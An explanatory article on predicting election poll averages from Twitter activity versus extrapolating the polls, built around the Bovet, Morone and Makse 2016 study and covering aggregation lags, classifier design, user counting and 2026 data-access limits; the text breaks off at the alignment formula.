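# Predicting Poll Averages from Social Media Activity, Compared with Extrapolating the Polls

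## What a poll average measures, and why it trails opinion

To predict a poll average from social media, researchers collect posts about the candidates in an election, work out which candidate each author favours, and turn the results into a daily series. They use that series to estimate where the average will stand several days later. In a poll, a firm questions a sample of people, often around a thousand, to estimate the views of a large population. A poll average combines many polls into a single figure for each day. A forecaster can also ignore social media and extrapolate from the average's past values, for instance by extending a straight line drawn through the last few weeks. The social media method is worth using only if it predicts the average better than extrapolation does.

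In the best-known test, *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates* (Bovet, Morone and Makse, 2018) compared a series built from 171 million tweets with the New York Times national polling average for the 2016 US presidential election.

Suppose that on Friday 9 September 2016 a campaign analyst wants to forecast the national poll average a week later. HuffPost (2016), the news site whose poll database the Times used, reported that day that its own average had Hillary Clinton 5 points ahead of Donald Trump, down from 8 in the middle of August. The analyst could assume that the lead will stay at 5, which is the no-change forecast. The analyst could also extend the recent trend. Clinton lost 3 points in about three weeks, so a straight line gives a lead of 4 on 16 September. Or the analyst could count how many Twitter users backed each candidate this week and assume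 that the polls have not caught up with them yet.

### The terms, with numbers

The analyst wants a nowcast, which is an estimate of a quantity's value now or a few days ahead, made before anyone has published the figure. The number of days ahead is called the horizon, and here it is seven. Organisations that average polls, called aggregators, use the word "nowcast" slightly differently. In 2026 the US polling site FiftyPlusOne published a nowcast that used polls of individual House and Senate races to estimate the Democrats' national lead at the time, which it put at 7 to 8 points.

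A leading indicator is a series whose movements tend to come before those of another series. If Clinton's support on Twitter drops on 5 September, the poll average drops on 15 September, and later movements show the same gap, then Twitter leads the polls by ten days.

The two-candidate share is a candidate's poll figure after the researcher removes undecided and third-party answers and rescales the rest to 100%. American Politics 101's *2016 Election Polls* (2016), a blog's copy of the Times page from late June 2016, has Clinton at 45% and Trump at 39%. Those add up to 84, so Clinton's two-candidate share is 45/84, or 53.6%, and Trump's is 46.4%. Researchers make this conversion because a classifier that sorts Twitter users into two camps has no category for people who are undecided or prefer a third candidate. A one-point rise in Clinton's share lowers Trump's by one point, so a half-point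 error in the share is a one-point error in the lead.

Correlation, written r, is one of the two numbers researchers mostly use to judge how well two series match. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the series rise and fall together. If the poll average goes 51, 52, 53, 54 over four days and the online series goes 51, 53, 52, 54, r is 0.8. Correlation ignores level and scale, so an online series of 40, 50, 60, 70 would correlate perfectly with the same poll average and still miss it by as much as 16 points.

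Root-mean-square error, or RMSE, measures the size of forecast errors by squaring each one, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. Four forecasts that miss by 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 points have an RMSE of 0.53. This is higher than their average miss of 0.4 because squaring gives the 1.0-point miss more weight.

### The target is the average, not the election

A campaign that learns on Friday what the polls will show next week can move money or staff a week sooner. A reporter can see whether a debate changed anything before the post-debate polls come in. Researchers can also test a method more thoroughly against a poll average, which has a new value every day, than against election results, which come every few years and can be predicted correctly by luck. Bovet and colleagues could compare their Twitter estimates with more than two months of daily values, from the start of September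 2016 to election day. A series that long is much harder to match by luck, although neighbouring days resemble each other, so the values are far from independent.

Even a perfect prediction of the poll average does not predict the election, because polls can miss the result, and nobody knows beforehand in which direction. For example, the polls on the morning of the 2026 midterms left control of the Senate uncertain. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes the forecaster G. Elliott Morris, who expected the Democrats to end up with 54 seats if the polls were wrong in the way they had been in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but with 50, short of a majority, if they were wrong in the way they had been in recent presidential years.

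### How an aggregator builds an average

Each poll in an average begins with fieldwork, the days when a polling firm interviews people. Fox News typically spends four days interviewing for a national survey and five for a state survey. After fieldwork, a firm adjusts the answers so that the sample resembles the population, then releases the results. An aggregator can enter the poll in its database only after the release.

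In the late-June copy of the Times page, the five newest polls had Clinton ahead by 5, 12, 5, 10 and 5 points. The firms had interviewed between 836 and 4,001 people over two to five days, using live telephone callers, automated calls or online surveys. The Times calculated a lead of 6 points from every poll in HuffPost's database except those with partisan sponsors, giving more weight to recent polls and to polls with larger samples. Bovet and colleagues count 270 polls in the average they used.

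The choice of weights can noticeably change a poll average. A plain mean of those five June polls gives Clinton 45.8% and Trump 38.4%, a lead of 7.4 points. Weighting each poll by its number of respondents cuts the lead to 6.5 points, because the largest poll had Clinton only 5 ahead and gets almost half the total weight. Aggregators tend to avoid giving one poll that much influence. HuffPost counted any sample above 3,000 as 3,000, which would cut the largest poll's share to about 42%. *How our Trump approval polling average works* (Morris, 2025) describes a rule for the aggregator 538 that used the square root of the sample size, because extra interviews bring diminishing returns. Under a plain square-root rule, the largest poll would get about a third of the weight.

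It is harder to decide how much weight to give recent polls, because there is no formula for it like the margin of error. Nate Silver's aggregator, Silver Bulletin, picks the settings that would have best predicted new polls over the following two weeks. If those settings work well, today's average is already a good forecast of next week's polls, so an outside series such as social media activity has less to add.

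Many aggregators also correct for house effects, which are persistent differences between one firm's results and those of other firms polling the same race. If a firm's polls are consistently 3 points more Democratic than other firms' polls, Silver Bulletin shifts them back by part of that difference. The shift is larger for firms that poll often, because their house effects are easier to estimate.

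The correction is never complete, so an average can move when opinion hasn't changed. *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* (Morris, 2026) examines a case from June 2026. The Democratic lead on the generic ballot, a question about which party people would support for the House, had fallen from 7 points to 5 in two weeks. Part of the fall was rounding, since the unrounded lead had gone from 6.7 to about 5.5. Morris thought that some of the remaining drop was real, but that much of it arose because the firms that happened to publish in those two weeks usually had numbers that leaned Republican. A series built from tweets can't predict which firms will publish next week, so even a perfect measure of opinion would miss the average by a little, and this accounts for some of the error in any nowcast.

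The last step is smoothing. The simplest method is a backward moving average, the mean of today's value and those of the preceding days. In 2016 HuffPost used a Kalman filter, a statistical model that treats each poll as a noisy reading of an underlying trend and changes its estimate of the trend only when several polls agree. A CNN poll that showed Trump ahead in early September therefore had little influence. HuffPost acknowledged that the filter reacts to real changes more slowly than an ordinary average does.

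### Who publishes averages in 2026

ABC closed 538 (formerly FiveThirtyEight) in March 2025, along with its public database of polls. Many newsrooms had relied on that database, and the New York Times took over maintaining a public one (Owen, 2025). When PolitiFact (2025) checked a claim about Trump's approval rating that November, it consulted eight aggregators: Silver Bulletin, FiftyPlusOne, Decision Desk HQ, RealClearPolitics, the Cook Political Report, the New York Times, VoteHub and Race to the WH. CNN, the Economist and Ballotpedia also publish averages.

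Poll aggregators use different methods. RealClearPolitics does not weight polls by sample size or recency or correct for house effects, according to *RealClearPolitics*, a profile by the forecasting project PollyVote. Decision Desk HQ also makes no adjustment for house effects or sample size, according to its *Polling Methodology*, but it accounts for recency and fits a smooth curve once a race has 15 polls. VoteHub combines a pollster's surveys into one before averaging, so a firm gets no extra weight for polling often. In 2024, the Cook Political Report used a list of 21 approved pollsters. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin use more elaborate statistical models that estimate the trend and the differences between pollsters together.

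These choices affect the averages. *TrumpWatch 2026, Part III* (2026), on the site Electoral-vote.com, lists nine averages of Trump's approval rating in May 2026. Net approval, the share approving minus the share disapproving, ranged from −17 at RealClear to −26 at CNN. Anyone predicting "the polls" therefore has to say which average they mean. A method fitted to one aggregator's figures reflects that aggregator's choices as well as public opinion.

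### Where the delay comes from

The delays at each stage of this process add up. Suppose support for a candidate has stood at 50% for months, then jumps to 53% on day 0 and stays there. Each day, one poll completes three days of interviews, and the firm publishes it two days later. The aggregator reports the plain mean of the 14 most recently published polls.

The 14 polls in the average came out one per day, the newest today and the oldest 13 days ago, so their mean age is (0 + 13)/2 = 6.5 days. In general, a backward average over w days delays a series by (w − 1)/2 days. Bovet and colleagues use this formula to correct for the smoothing of their own Twitter series. Fieldwork adds another day, because when a three-day poll closes, its interviews are zero, one and two days old, or one day on average. Publication adds two more days, so the total delay is 6.5 + 1 + 2 = 9.5 days.

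The published average then moves like this:

| Day | True support | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 50.1 |
| 4 | 53.0 | 50.4 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
| 9 | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| 12 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| 15 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| 17 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

The average reaches the halfway mark, 51.5, on day 9, nine and a half days after opinion passed it between day −1 and day 0. Four days after the jump, the average has moved less than half a point, which a reader would probably attribute to noise.

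Someone with a perfect daily measure of opinion could have written down the whole right-hand column on day 0, provided that opinion then held still, because the change had already happened but had not yet shown up in the polls. An online series can therefore lead a poll average by about ten days without its users knowing anything about the future. Bovet and colleagues found a ten-day lead in 2016. They attributed it partly to the time pollsters need to carry out and compile surveys, and partly to opinion spreading more slowly through the general population than on Twitter. The arithmetic suggests that the first cause alone could account for most of the lead, but this remains uncertain because the Times's brief note on its method gives no window length, and a heavy weight on fresh polls would shorten the delay.

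The same slowness helps a forecaster who uses only past polls. Between day 4 and day 15 the published average rises by about 0.2 points a day, and a straight line through its recent values would predict the next few days very well. The line fails at the start, when the average has not yet begun to move, and at the end, when the line keeps rising after the average has stopped. An online series can improve the forecast most at those two points.

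The delay depends on the aggregator. The Daybreak poll, which the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran in 2016, questioned more than 400 members of a fixed panel each day and published the average of the past week's answers. By the formula, a seven-day average runs three days late. The Los Angeles Times' *Where the presidential race stands today* warned that the poll "lags somewhat in responding to major events".

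At the other extreme, Cook Political Report's *About the relaunched 2024 Harris vs. Trump National Polling Average* (2024) describes a 60-day window in which a poll one day old counts about twice as much as a poll one month old. If the weights decline smoothly and polls arrive at an even rate, the typical interview in the average is about three weeks old. It would be much easier for an online series to lead the Cook average than to lead the Daybreak poll, but the longer lead would not mean that the series measured public opinion any better.

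Smoothing can make an average lag even after it includes the new polls. FiftyPlusOne's *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026) describes a bad case from the site's own average. Eric Swalwell, a candidate for governor of California, suspended his campaign on 13 April 2026 after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. Polls taken afterwards put him in the low single digits, but on 28 April the site's average still had him at 11.8%, within a point of where he had been all spring.

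This happened because the model assumed that support usually moves by about 0.3 points a day, so it discounted a collapse as noise, and because it tied each day's value to a running average that still included many polls from before the scandal. The site now marks such events in the model. For about two weeks after one, the model allows much larger daily moves, starting at ten times the usual size, and relies mostly on polls taken since. With the same polls, the new version put Swalwell at 3.2%.

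FiftyPlusOne does not claim to have eliminated the trade-off between reacting quickly to real events and staying steady in ordinary weeks. The patch also depends on a person deciding whether an event was big enough to count, which is easier for a candidate's withdrawal than for a middling debate.

### The average as published and the average as revised

An aggregator that fits a trend through all its polls can redraw the entire line every day. The value for 1 September may change on 5 September, when polls with interviews from around the 1st come in. Each date therefore has a real-time value, which readers saw on that day, and a revised value, which the chart shows later.

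A poll average can change without any new polls. FiftyPlusOne's *An updated generic ballot polling average for the election cycle* (2026) explains why the site's curve looked different on the morning of 25 June 2026 from the morning before, although nobody had yet entered any polls for the day. The site had changed how it combined polls of registered voters with polls of likely voters, and had recalculated its past averages to match. The current lead was 5.5 points under both versions, but the earlier values differed. In 2016, a new feature on HuffPost's charts made its averages slightly wrong for a few days, until its staff found the fault and corrected the figures.

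The revised line is better for seeing how a campaign went, but it can mislead a researcher who is testing a forecast. In the earlier example, a candidate's support jumped from 50% to 53%. If the aggregator later redraws the line, dating every interview to the day it took place and averaging over the seven days on either side, the revised line passes 51.5% at the moment of the jump. The online series that led the real-time average by nine and a half days then has no lead over the revised line.

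The revised line also starts to rise seven days before anyone changed their mind. By day −1 it is at 51.4, because its window extends seven days ahead, to day 6. A researcher who fits a straight line to those values to make a forecast dated day −1 is using polls that had not yet been taken. Revised data therefore makes the lead of social media look shorter and the poll-only forecast look more accurate.

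Bovet and colleagues report accessing the Times page on 24 April 2017, more than five months after the election. They do not say whether the values for earlier days were the ones first published. If the Times had revised them, the ten-day lead would be more impressive than the delay arithmetic makes it look, and the poll-only forecasts in the same study would have had an advantage that no forecaster had in 2016.

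Researchers can avoid the problem by saving the average every day as it appears, or by choosing an aggregator that does not revise past values. Decision Desk HQ's *Methodology* describes fitting a new curve every day while keeping the results from previous days unchanged. For any given day, the firm also uses only polls that began on or before that day. This start-date rule would not be enough on its own, because a poll could begin on the 10th and come out on the 15th. If the firm redrew the whole curve on the 16th, that poll could change the value for the 10th, even though nobody had seen it at the time.

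## Collecting posts and working out whom each user supports

Aggregators publish the poll average, but researchers have to build the online series themselves. Some of the choices Bovet and colleagues made in building theirs determined which candidate came out ahead.

### Collecting the tweets

Two searches ran through Twitter's Search API, which lets programs request tweets, from 1 June 2016 until election day on 8 November. One used the terms "trump", "realdonaldtrump" or "donaldtrump", and the other "hillary", "clinton" or "hillaryclinton". The Trump search returned 98 million tweets from 6.7 million users, and the Clinton search 78 million from 8.8 million. Some tweets named both candidates, so the total was 171 million tweets, from 11 million users.

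On an average day, 375,000 people sent 1.1 million of these tweets. The numbers varied widely because conventions and debates drew in people who otherwise said nothing about the election. The researchers lost 15 of the 161 days of data to connection errors.

Searching for "trump" also returns tweets about card games, and searching for "clinton" returns tweets about Bill Clinton. To see whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis on tweets that contained a full name, such as "donald" together with "trump", or an account name. Of the 158 million tweets that had passed their filter for automated posts, 58 million met this stricter rule, but the results barely changed. The researchers could not check the Search API in the same way, and they list Twitter's choice of which tweets to return as a source of unknown bias.

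Researchers also have to choose in advance which candidates' names to search for. Between December 2016 and January 2017, the same team collected tweets about the French presidential election by searching for François Fillon, Marine Le Pen and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the three main candidates confirmed at the time, so the data did not cover Emmanuel Macron, who won.

### Removing automated posts

Each tweet came with a label naming the software that sent it. Bovet and colleagues kept only tweets from Twitter's own apps and website, which they call official clients. These made up 92% of the total. The filter removed tweets from Hootsuite and SocialFlow, which newsrooms and brands use to schedule posts, and from programs with names like "DropOuthillary1". It takes little computation and works on old tweets one at a time, whereas most bot detectors need an account's recent history.

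The researchers compared the filter with Botometer, a bot detector that scores accounts on more than a thousand features. They drew 200 accounts that used only official clients and 200 that had used some other client at least once. Of these 400, 345 still existed. They flagged an account if more than half of its latest 200 tweets came from unofficial clients, and 120 accounts met this criterion. Botometer gave 60 accounts a score that suggests a bot.

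The filter and Botometer both classed about 46 accounts as bots. The filter caught 77% of the accounts that Botometer considered bots (a recall of 0.77), but Botometer considered only 38% of the flagged accounts bots (a precision of 0.38). Most of the flagged accounts probably belonged to people or organisations that used scheduling software. Half of the test accounts came from users of unofficial clients, so the precision of 0.38 is not an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and Botometer also makes mistakes.

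The filter's low precision does little harm, since it discards only 8% of tweets and loses mostly professional accounts. The automated accounts it lets through are a bigger worry. A bot run through the official app would have passed, as would language-model posts that someone pastes in today.

### Sorting hashtags into two camps

To train a program to recognise a Clinton supporter's tweet, researchers need many tweets already labelled by which candidate they support. People can label a few thousand by hand. Bovet and colleagues got more than 800,000 from the first three months alone by using hashtags as labels, since someone who tweets #ImWithHer usually supports Clinton.

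The researchers started with four of the most common hashtags: #MAGA for Trump, #ImWithHer for Clinton, #NeverTrump against Trump and #NeverHillary against Clinton. To find other hashtags that people used alongside these, they built a network in which each hashtag is a point and a line joins any two that appear in the same tweet. For June to September, the network had 83,159 hashtags and 589,566 lines.

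Most of those lines were meaningless, because two popular hashtags will sometimes appear in the same tweet by chance. For each pair, the researchers calculated p, the probability of seeing that many shared tweets by chance, given how often each hashtag appeared and how many tweets there were. They kept a line only if p was below one in a million.

Suppose one hashtag appears in 10,000 of a million tweets and another appears in 1,000. By chance alone, they would share about 10 tweets. Sharing 14 is unremarkable, since chance would produce 14 or more about one time in seven. The pair would have to share about 29 to pass the test. After the researchers applied this test and dropped fragments not connected to the main network, 8,299 hashtags and 26,429 lines remained.

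Each surviving line has a weight, s = log(10⁻⁶/p), which is larger the less likely the overlap is to be an accident. With base-10 logarithms, a p of one in a billion gives a weight of 3. To place a new hashtag, the researchers added up the weights of its lines to hashtags already in Clinton's camp (for her or against Trump), did the same for Trump's camp, and put the hashtag in the camp with the larger sum. For example, a hashtag with lines of weight 12 to #NeverTrump, 5 to #ImWithHer and 9 to #MAGA would go to Clinton's camp, by 17 to 9. Comparing the sums matters because a hashtag can have lines to both camps, since people often add the other side's slogans to their insults.

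A hashtag also had to appear more than a thousandth as often as the most frequent one in its camp. #MAGA appeared 1.14 million times that summer, so the threshold for Trump's camp was about 1,140 uses.

A person then checked the hashtags and kept only those that referred directly to a candidate, a party or a slogan and also expressed an opinion. Bovet and colleagues give examples in the 2017 preprint of the study. On Clinton's side they accepted #StrongerTogether and #DumpTrump but rejected #racist, #vote and #TrumpUniversity. On Trump's side they accepted #TrumpTrain and #HillaryForPrison but rejected #FBI, #jobs and #RadicalIslam. The rejected hashtags were statistically tied to one camp, but they name subjects that the other camp could later take up.

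The researchers added the accepted hashtags to the two camps, searched their neighbours, and removed any hashtag that no longer met the rule. They repeated this until the list stopped changing, which took three rounds. Over the whole campaign, they collected 60 hashtags for Trump and 62 against him, and 52 for Clinton and 65 against her.

As a check, the researchers ran an algorithm that finds clusters in a network without using any information about the camps. On the summer data, it found four clusters, which matched the four categories, and the two clusters in each camp were close together. The researchers say that if the hashtags on a topic don't split into clear groups, the topic isn't polarised enough for their method.

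The human check is the least repeatable step. To see how much it mattered, the team reclassified every user three times, each time using a random 90% of the final hashtags. The daily shares differed from the original by a root-mean-square of 2.7 points, which the team calls slight. The difference matters little if it is roughly the same every day, because researchers rescale the series to match the polls anyway, which removes a constant gap, but it would matter more if it grew or shrank over the campaign.

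### From hashtags to a classifier

Only a minority of tweets contain one of these hashtags. To label the others, Bovet and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a model that gives every word a positive or negative weight and converts the sum into a probability. They trained it on tweets that each had hashtags from only one camp. They left out retweets, so that one popular message would not count thousands of times, and used equal numbers of tweets from each camp, 835,808 in total for the period up to September.

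Before training the model, the researchers deleted the hashtags they had used to assign labels. Otherwise it would have learned to associate #MAGA with Trump, which doesn't help classify tweets without hashtags. The model used the remaining words, pairs of words, emoticons, web links and other hashtags, about 3.5 million features in all. Links were useful because people on each side share different articles.

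The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 was 0.81 with the full hashtag list and 0.73 when they trained only on tweets containing the four starting hashtags. These tests used tweets whose authors chose to label themselves, which are probably easier to classify than most, so the researchers also labelled 500 random tweets by hand. On these, F1 was 0.79.

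That score leaves out the 4.2% of the 500 tweets that the researchers judged neutral and another 6.4% that they could not decide on. If all of those count as errors, the classifier was right 72% of the time. It assigns every tweet to one camp or the other, even a reporter's neutral tweet about a rally.

With more than a million tweets a day, an error rate of one in five may not be serious if the errors cancel out. *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010), one of the first comparisons of Twitter with opinion polls, argued that they do when the aim is to measure a whole population, unless they are related to opinion itself. The 2017 preprint of the Bovet study, however, warns that errors in individual labels can grow to 15 or 20% when researchers add up the labels.

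Classifier errors are harmless when they are equally common in both camps, because they shrink every change in support by the same proportion, and rescaling can undo that. Suppose 55 of 100 users support Clinton, each user posts once, and the classifier is right 80% of the time for both camps. It correctly assigns 44 of Clinton's supporters to her and wrongly assigns her 9 of Trump's, so her measured support is 53%. If her true support rises by five points to 60%, her measured support rises by only three points, to 56%.

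Now suppose her support stays at 55%, but Trump's supporters adopt a new slogan that the classifier misreads, and its accuracy on their tweets drops to 70%. Clinton's measured share rises from 53% to 57.5%, and collecting more tweets does not correct the error. So a mediocre classifier with steady errors may track a trend better than a more accurate one whose errors change over time.

### Counting users instead of posts

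The classifier labels tweets, but polls measure people's support, so for each day Bovet and colleagues assigned each user to the camp that most of that user's tweets supported. They left unclassified the roughly 4.5% of users whose tweets were evenly split. A candidate's support share for the day is the fraction of users in that candidate's camp.

On average, Clinton's supporters posted 2.6 times a day and Trump's 3.9 times. Imagine a day on which 55 Clinton supporters and 45 Trump supporters post at those rates:

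| | Users | Posts per user | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters | 55 | 2.6 | 143 |
| Trump supporters | 45 | 3.9 | 176 |
| Clinton's share | 55% | | 45% |

Clinton's supporters make up 55% of users but write only 45% of posts, and Trump's supporters account for the rest. If Trump's supporters became excited the next day and posted twice as often, Clinton's share of posts would fall to 29%, while her share of users would stay the same.

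In the real data too, the most committed users leaned towards Trump and the wider crowd towards Clinton. Trump led among users who posted at least 67 of the collected tweets over the campaign. He also led on most days in the core of the network, about 22,000 people a day who were all linked to one another through chains of retweets, replies and mentions. Studying only the most active accounts would have suggested that Trump had a comfortable lead on Twitter.

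Counting users once a day still gives more weight to those who post on more days, because someone who posts on 100 days counts 100 times over the campaign. The daily figures averaged 55% for Clinton, 40% for Trump and 5% unclassified. When Bovet and colleagues counted each person once for the whole period, the figures were 64% for Clinton, 28% for Trump and 8% unclassified.

The daily count also misses supporters who don't post. In the invented example, if 20 of Clinton's 55 supporters are silent one day, her share falls to 35 out of 80, or 44%, again without anyone changing their mind. In the real data, the daily number of Clinton's supporters varied 2.1 times as much as Trump's. Her share of users rose and fell with the number of her supporters who were posting (rank correlation 0.72), while Trump's share had a weak negative correlation with the number of his (−0.28). On 28 October the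 FBI director, James Comey, told Congress that investigators had found new emails that might bear on the inquiry into Clinton. Trump's share then rose, mainly because fewer of Clinton's supporters posted.

The series therefore partly measures enthusiasm. It could still predict polls, which also depend on who is willing to answer, but a fall in Clinton's support share is weaker evidence of lost voters than it appears.

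### Simpler measures, tested on the same tweets

Most earlier studies used simpler methods. Bovet and colleagues calculated several of them on their own 2016 data and compared each with the Times's poll average, using a 13-day moving average every time:

| Daily measure | How it gives Clinton's share | Result in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | Users naming Clinton, out of those naming Clinton plus those naming Trump | Mostly below 50% |
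| Mentions with sentiment | Users positive about Clinton or negative about Trump, out of all users positive or negative about either | Mostly below 50% |
| Four hashtags | Users of #ImWithHer or #NeverTrump, out of users of any of the four | Mostly below 50% |
| Classifier trained on the four hashtags | Users whose tweets fall mostly in Clinton's camp | Follows the poll trend, r = 0.90 |
| Classifier trained on the full list | As above | Follows the poll trend, r = 0.94 |

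Clinton led the polls for almost the whole campaign, so three of the five measures had the wrong leader. Researchers shift and rescale an online series before comparing it with the polls, which can correct a wrong level. But these three measures also matched the shape of the poll curve poorly, which shifting and rescaling can't correct.

Two of the rows use the same four hashtags but give different results because they count different users. Users who posted only one camp's hashtags made up less than a tenth of the 11 million, and 58% of them were on Trump's side even with the full hashtag list. People who put slogans in their tweets are mostly activists. The classifier learns from their tweets and then labels everyone else, including the much larger number of people who tweeted about the debates without ever using a slogan.

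Most of the improvement over the older measures came from that step. Extending the list from four hashtags to more than 200 raised the correlation by 0.04 and cut the typical error after fitting from 0.40 to 0.31 points. That gain is useful, but a researcher with little time could skip the hashtag network and still get most of the benefit. These results come from one election with two very well-known candidates, and the people who ran the comparison had designed the winning method.

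O'Connor and colleagues measured sentiment in the simplest way, with a list of about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. They counted a tweet as positive if it contained any positive word and as negative if it contained any negative one, then divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. The list included the noun "will" as a mildly positive word, so any tweet saying "he will lose" counted as positive. Small changes in the search term also had large effects. The ratio for tweets containing "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with Gallup's index of economic confidence, but for "job" the correlation was 0.10.

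In the 2009 data, the sentiment ratio for "obama" correlated quite well with his declining approval rating (0.73), but in the 2008 election data it had almost no correlation with his support in the polls (−0.08). Obama's and McCain's sentiment scores also rose and fell slightly together in 2008, although the scores of competing candidates should move in opposite directions.

Word lists cope badly with slang and irony, so Bovet and colleagues instead measured sentiment with a classifier trained on tweets that contained happy or sad emoticons and emojis. Clinton still came out below 50% most of the time. A tweet's emotion doesn't necessarily show whom its writer supports. "Furious at what the FBI is doing to Hillary" is an angry tweet about Clinton from someone who will vote for her, but a sentiment measure counts it against her.

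The alternative is stance detection, which means working out whether a text is for or against a particular target. In their survey *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tweet that calls climate change the world's "biggest terror threat". The words are gloomy, but the tweet supports the claim that climate change is a serious concern. The Bovet classifier is an older kind of stance detector, with two possible answers and training examples from a single campaign.

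Large language models can now do the same job with much less preparation. In the zero-shot approach, a researcher describes the task and asks the model to label each post. In the few-shot approach, the researcher adds a handful of labelled examples. Someone with thousands of labelled posts can still train a model on them in the usual supervised way, and Pangtey and colleagues describe this as the most common method. (Some researchers also use language models to turn users into a survey-like sample, which is a different task.)

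For a daily support series, a language model's greatest advantage may be that it can label a post "neither". In the hand-labelled sample from 2016, that would have kept about a tenth of the tweets from being assigned to a camp by default. A language model also doesn't need the hashtag network, so it can work on platforms or topics where few people use slogans. However, labelling a million posts a day is expensive, and the model may misread slang that appeared after its training ended. Pangtey and colleagues also list implied opinions and cultural bias among the unsolved problems.

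Even perfect labels would leave out supporters who don't post. The 2016 series moved mainly because Clinton's supporters started and stopped posting, so a better classifier would have recorded the same movement with less noise.

### Why attention is not support

People talk about a candidate for many reasons besides liking them, so a mention count measures attention, which can rise because of a good speech or a scandal. For example, if 100,000 users name Clinton and 150,000 name Trump on a normal day, she has 40% of mentions. If 300,000 users then name her on the day the FBI letter comes out, one of the worst days of her campaign, and Trump's number stays the same, her share rises to 67%.

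The number of times a candidate is mentioned can be a misleading measure of support. In the 2008 data, O'Connor and colleagues found that the number of tweets naming Obama, averaged over 15 days, had a correlation of 0.79 with his support in the polls. But the number naming McCain also had a correlation of 0.74 with Obama's support. They attributed this to election news, which led people to mention both names more often and was mostly good for Obama in 2008. A forecaster who relied on this pattern would have been misled in a campaign where the news favoured the other side.

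The 2013 German federal election showed no such pattern. Jungherr and colleagues compared daily mentions of each party with its polls, and the highest correlation they found was 0.28, for the Alternative für Deutschland, according to Bovet and colleagues.

A candidate's share of attention depends on whether one counts tweets or users. In the 2016 data, the Trump search returned 98 million tweets over the whole campaign and the Clinton search returned 78 million, so Clinton received 44% of the mentions. Counting users instead gives her 57%, because 8.8 million users named her and 6.7 million named him. Neither figure measures which candidate those users supported.

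Attention may still be a useful supplement. It quickly shows that something has happened, which could help a forecaster decide when to distrust a trend line, but the forecaster needs stance to know which candidate gained.

### What a researcher can collect in 2026

Repeating the 2016 study on the same platform would now be expensive. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X then sold access through flat plans at $200 and $5,000, but has since replaced the $200 plan with pay-per-use pricing aimed at hobbyists, prototypes and small applications (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Commercial users still need an Enterprise contract.

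In its July 2026 price list, X charged half a cent for each post read and one cent for each user profile, so reading 171 million tweets would cost $855,000. O'Connor and colleagues put the cost of a standard telephone poll of a thousand people at tens of thousands of dollars in 2010, so $855,000 would pay for a good number of polls.

The volume limit is a greater obstacle than the price. X now caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million posts a month, and collecting posts about the 2016 election would have used that up in under three days. Customers who need more have to negotiate an Enterprise contract, for which X publishes no prices.

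A researcher could stay under the cap by sampling about 100,000 posts a day, at a cost of $15,000 a month. That is enough to estimate a percentage precisely, but heavy posters would again be overrepresented. In 2016, the sample would have been one post in eleven. A Trump supporter who posted 3.9 times a day would have had a 31% chance of appearing in it, and a Clinton supporter who posted 2.6 times a day would have had a 22% chance. With 55 Clinton supporters for every 45 Trump supporters, Clinton would have had 46% of the sampled users, close to her 45% of posts, even though the researcher counted people rather than posts. To correct for this, the researcher would have to find out how often each user posts and give less weight to those who post often.

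Other platforms differ in how easily a researcher can collect and classify posts. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, and anyone can read its public posts as they appear. Reddit began charging heavy users of its data in 2023, and its users rarely write hashtags, which the Bovet method starts from, so a researcher would need a language model or hand labels instead. TikTok opened a research interface in 2023, but academics have to apply for it, and much of the opinion is in speech and images. On any of these platforms, the method also needs supporters of both sides. If one side's supporters have mostly moved elsewhere, the daily share will depend on the few who stayed.

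In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. These are platforms that at least 45 million people in the EU, about 10% of the population, use each month. They include X and TikTok, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes from a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, describes the article as helpful but not a perfect solution.

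X has resisted giving researchers access to its data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researchers' access (Bekavac and Palmieri, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, 2026). The Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly and set tight quotas. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix these problems, although its advisory body, the Board for Digital Services, had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026).

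Il Sole 24 Ore reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, which includes free data for researchers. That puts the deadline in January 2027. Elon Musk is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has announced it will join his case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The law also offers access to platforms' internal data for researchers vetted by national regulators. The European Commission published the rules for this access in July 2025, and in May 2026 it was still meeting with platforms to help launch the first requests. With internal data, researchers could answer questions that Bovet and colleagues had to leave open, such as which tweets the search interface left out.

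Applicants for internal data must be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to fundamental rights. A European academic researching how a platform affects the debate before a national election has a reasonable case, but a campaign analyst who wants to predict next week's US poll average does not and will probably have to pay X's prices.

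## Smoothing, shifting and rescaling the series to match the polls

A raw online series is a poor forecast of a poll average, even when both follow the same opinion. In 2016 Clinton's daily support share on Twitter averaged 58% of classified users (55 out of 95), several points above her two-candidate share in the polls. The series also jumped from day to day and changed direction before the polls did. Researchers smooth it to remove the jumps, shift it to correct the timing, and rescale it to correct its level and the size of its swings.

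### The alignment formula

Bovet and colleagues combined these steps in one formula:

predicted poll share on day i = A × (smoothed support share on day i − t_d) + b

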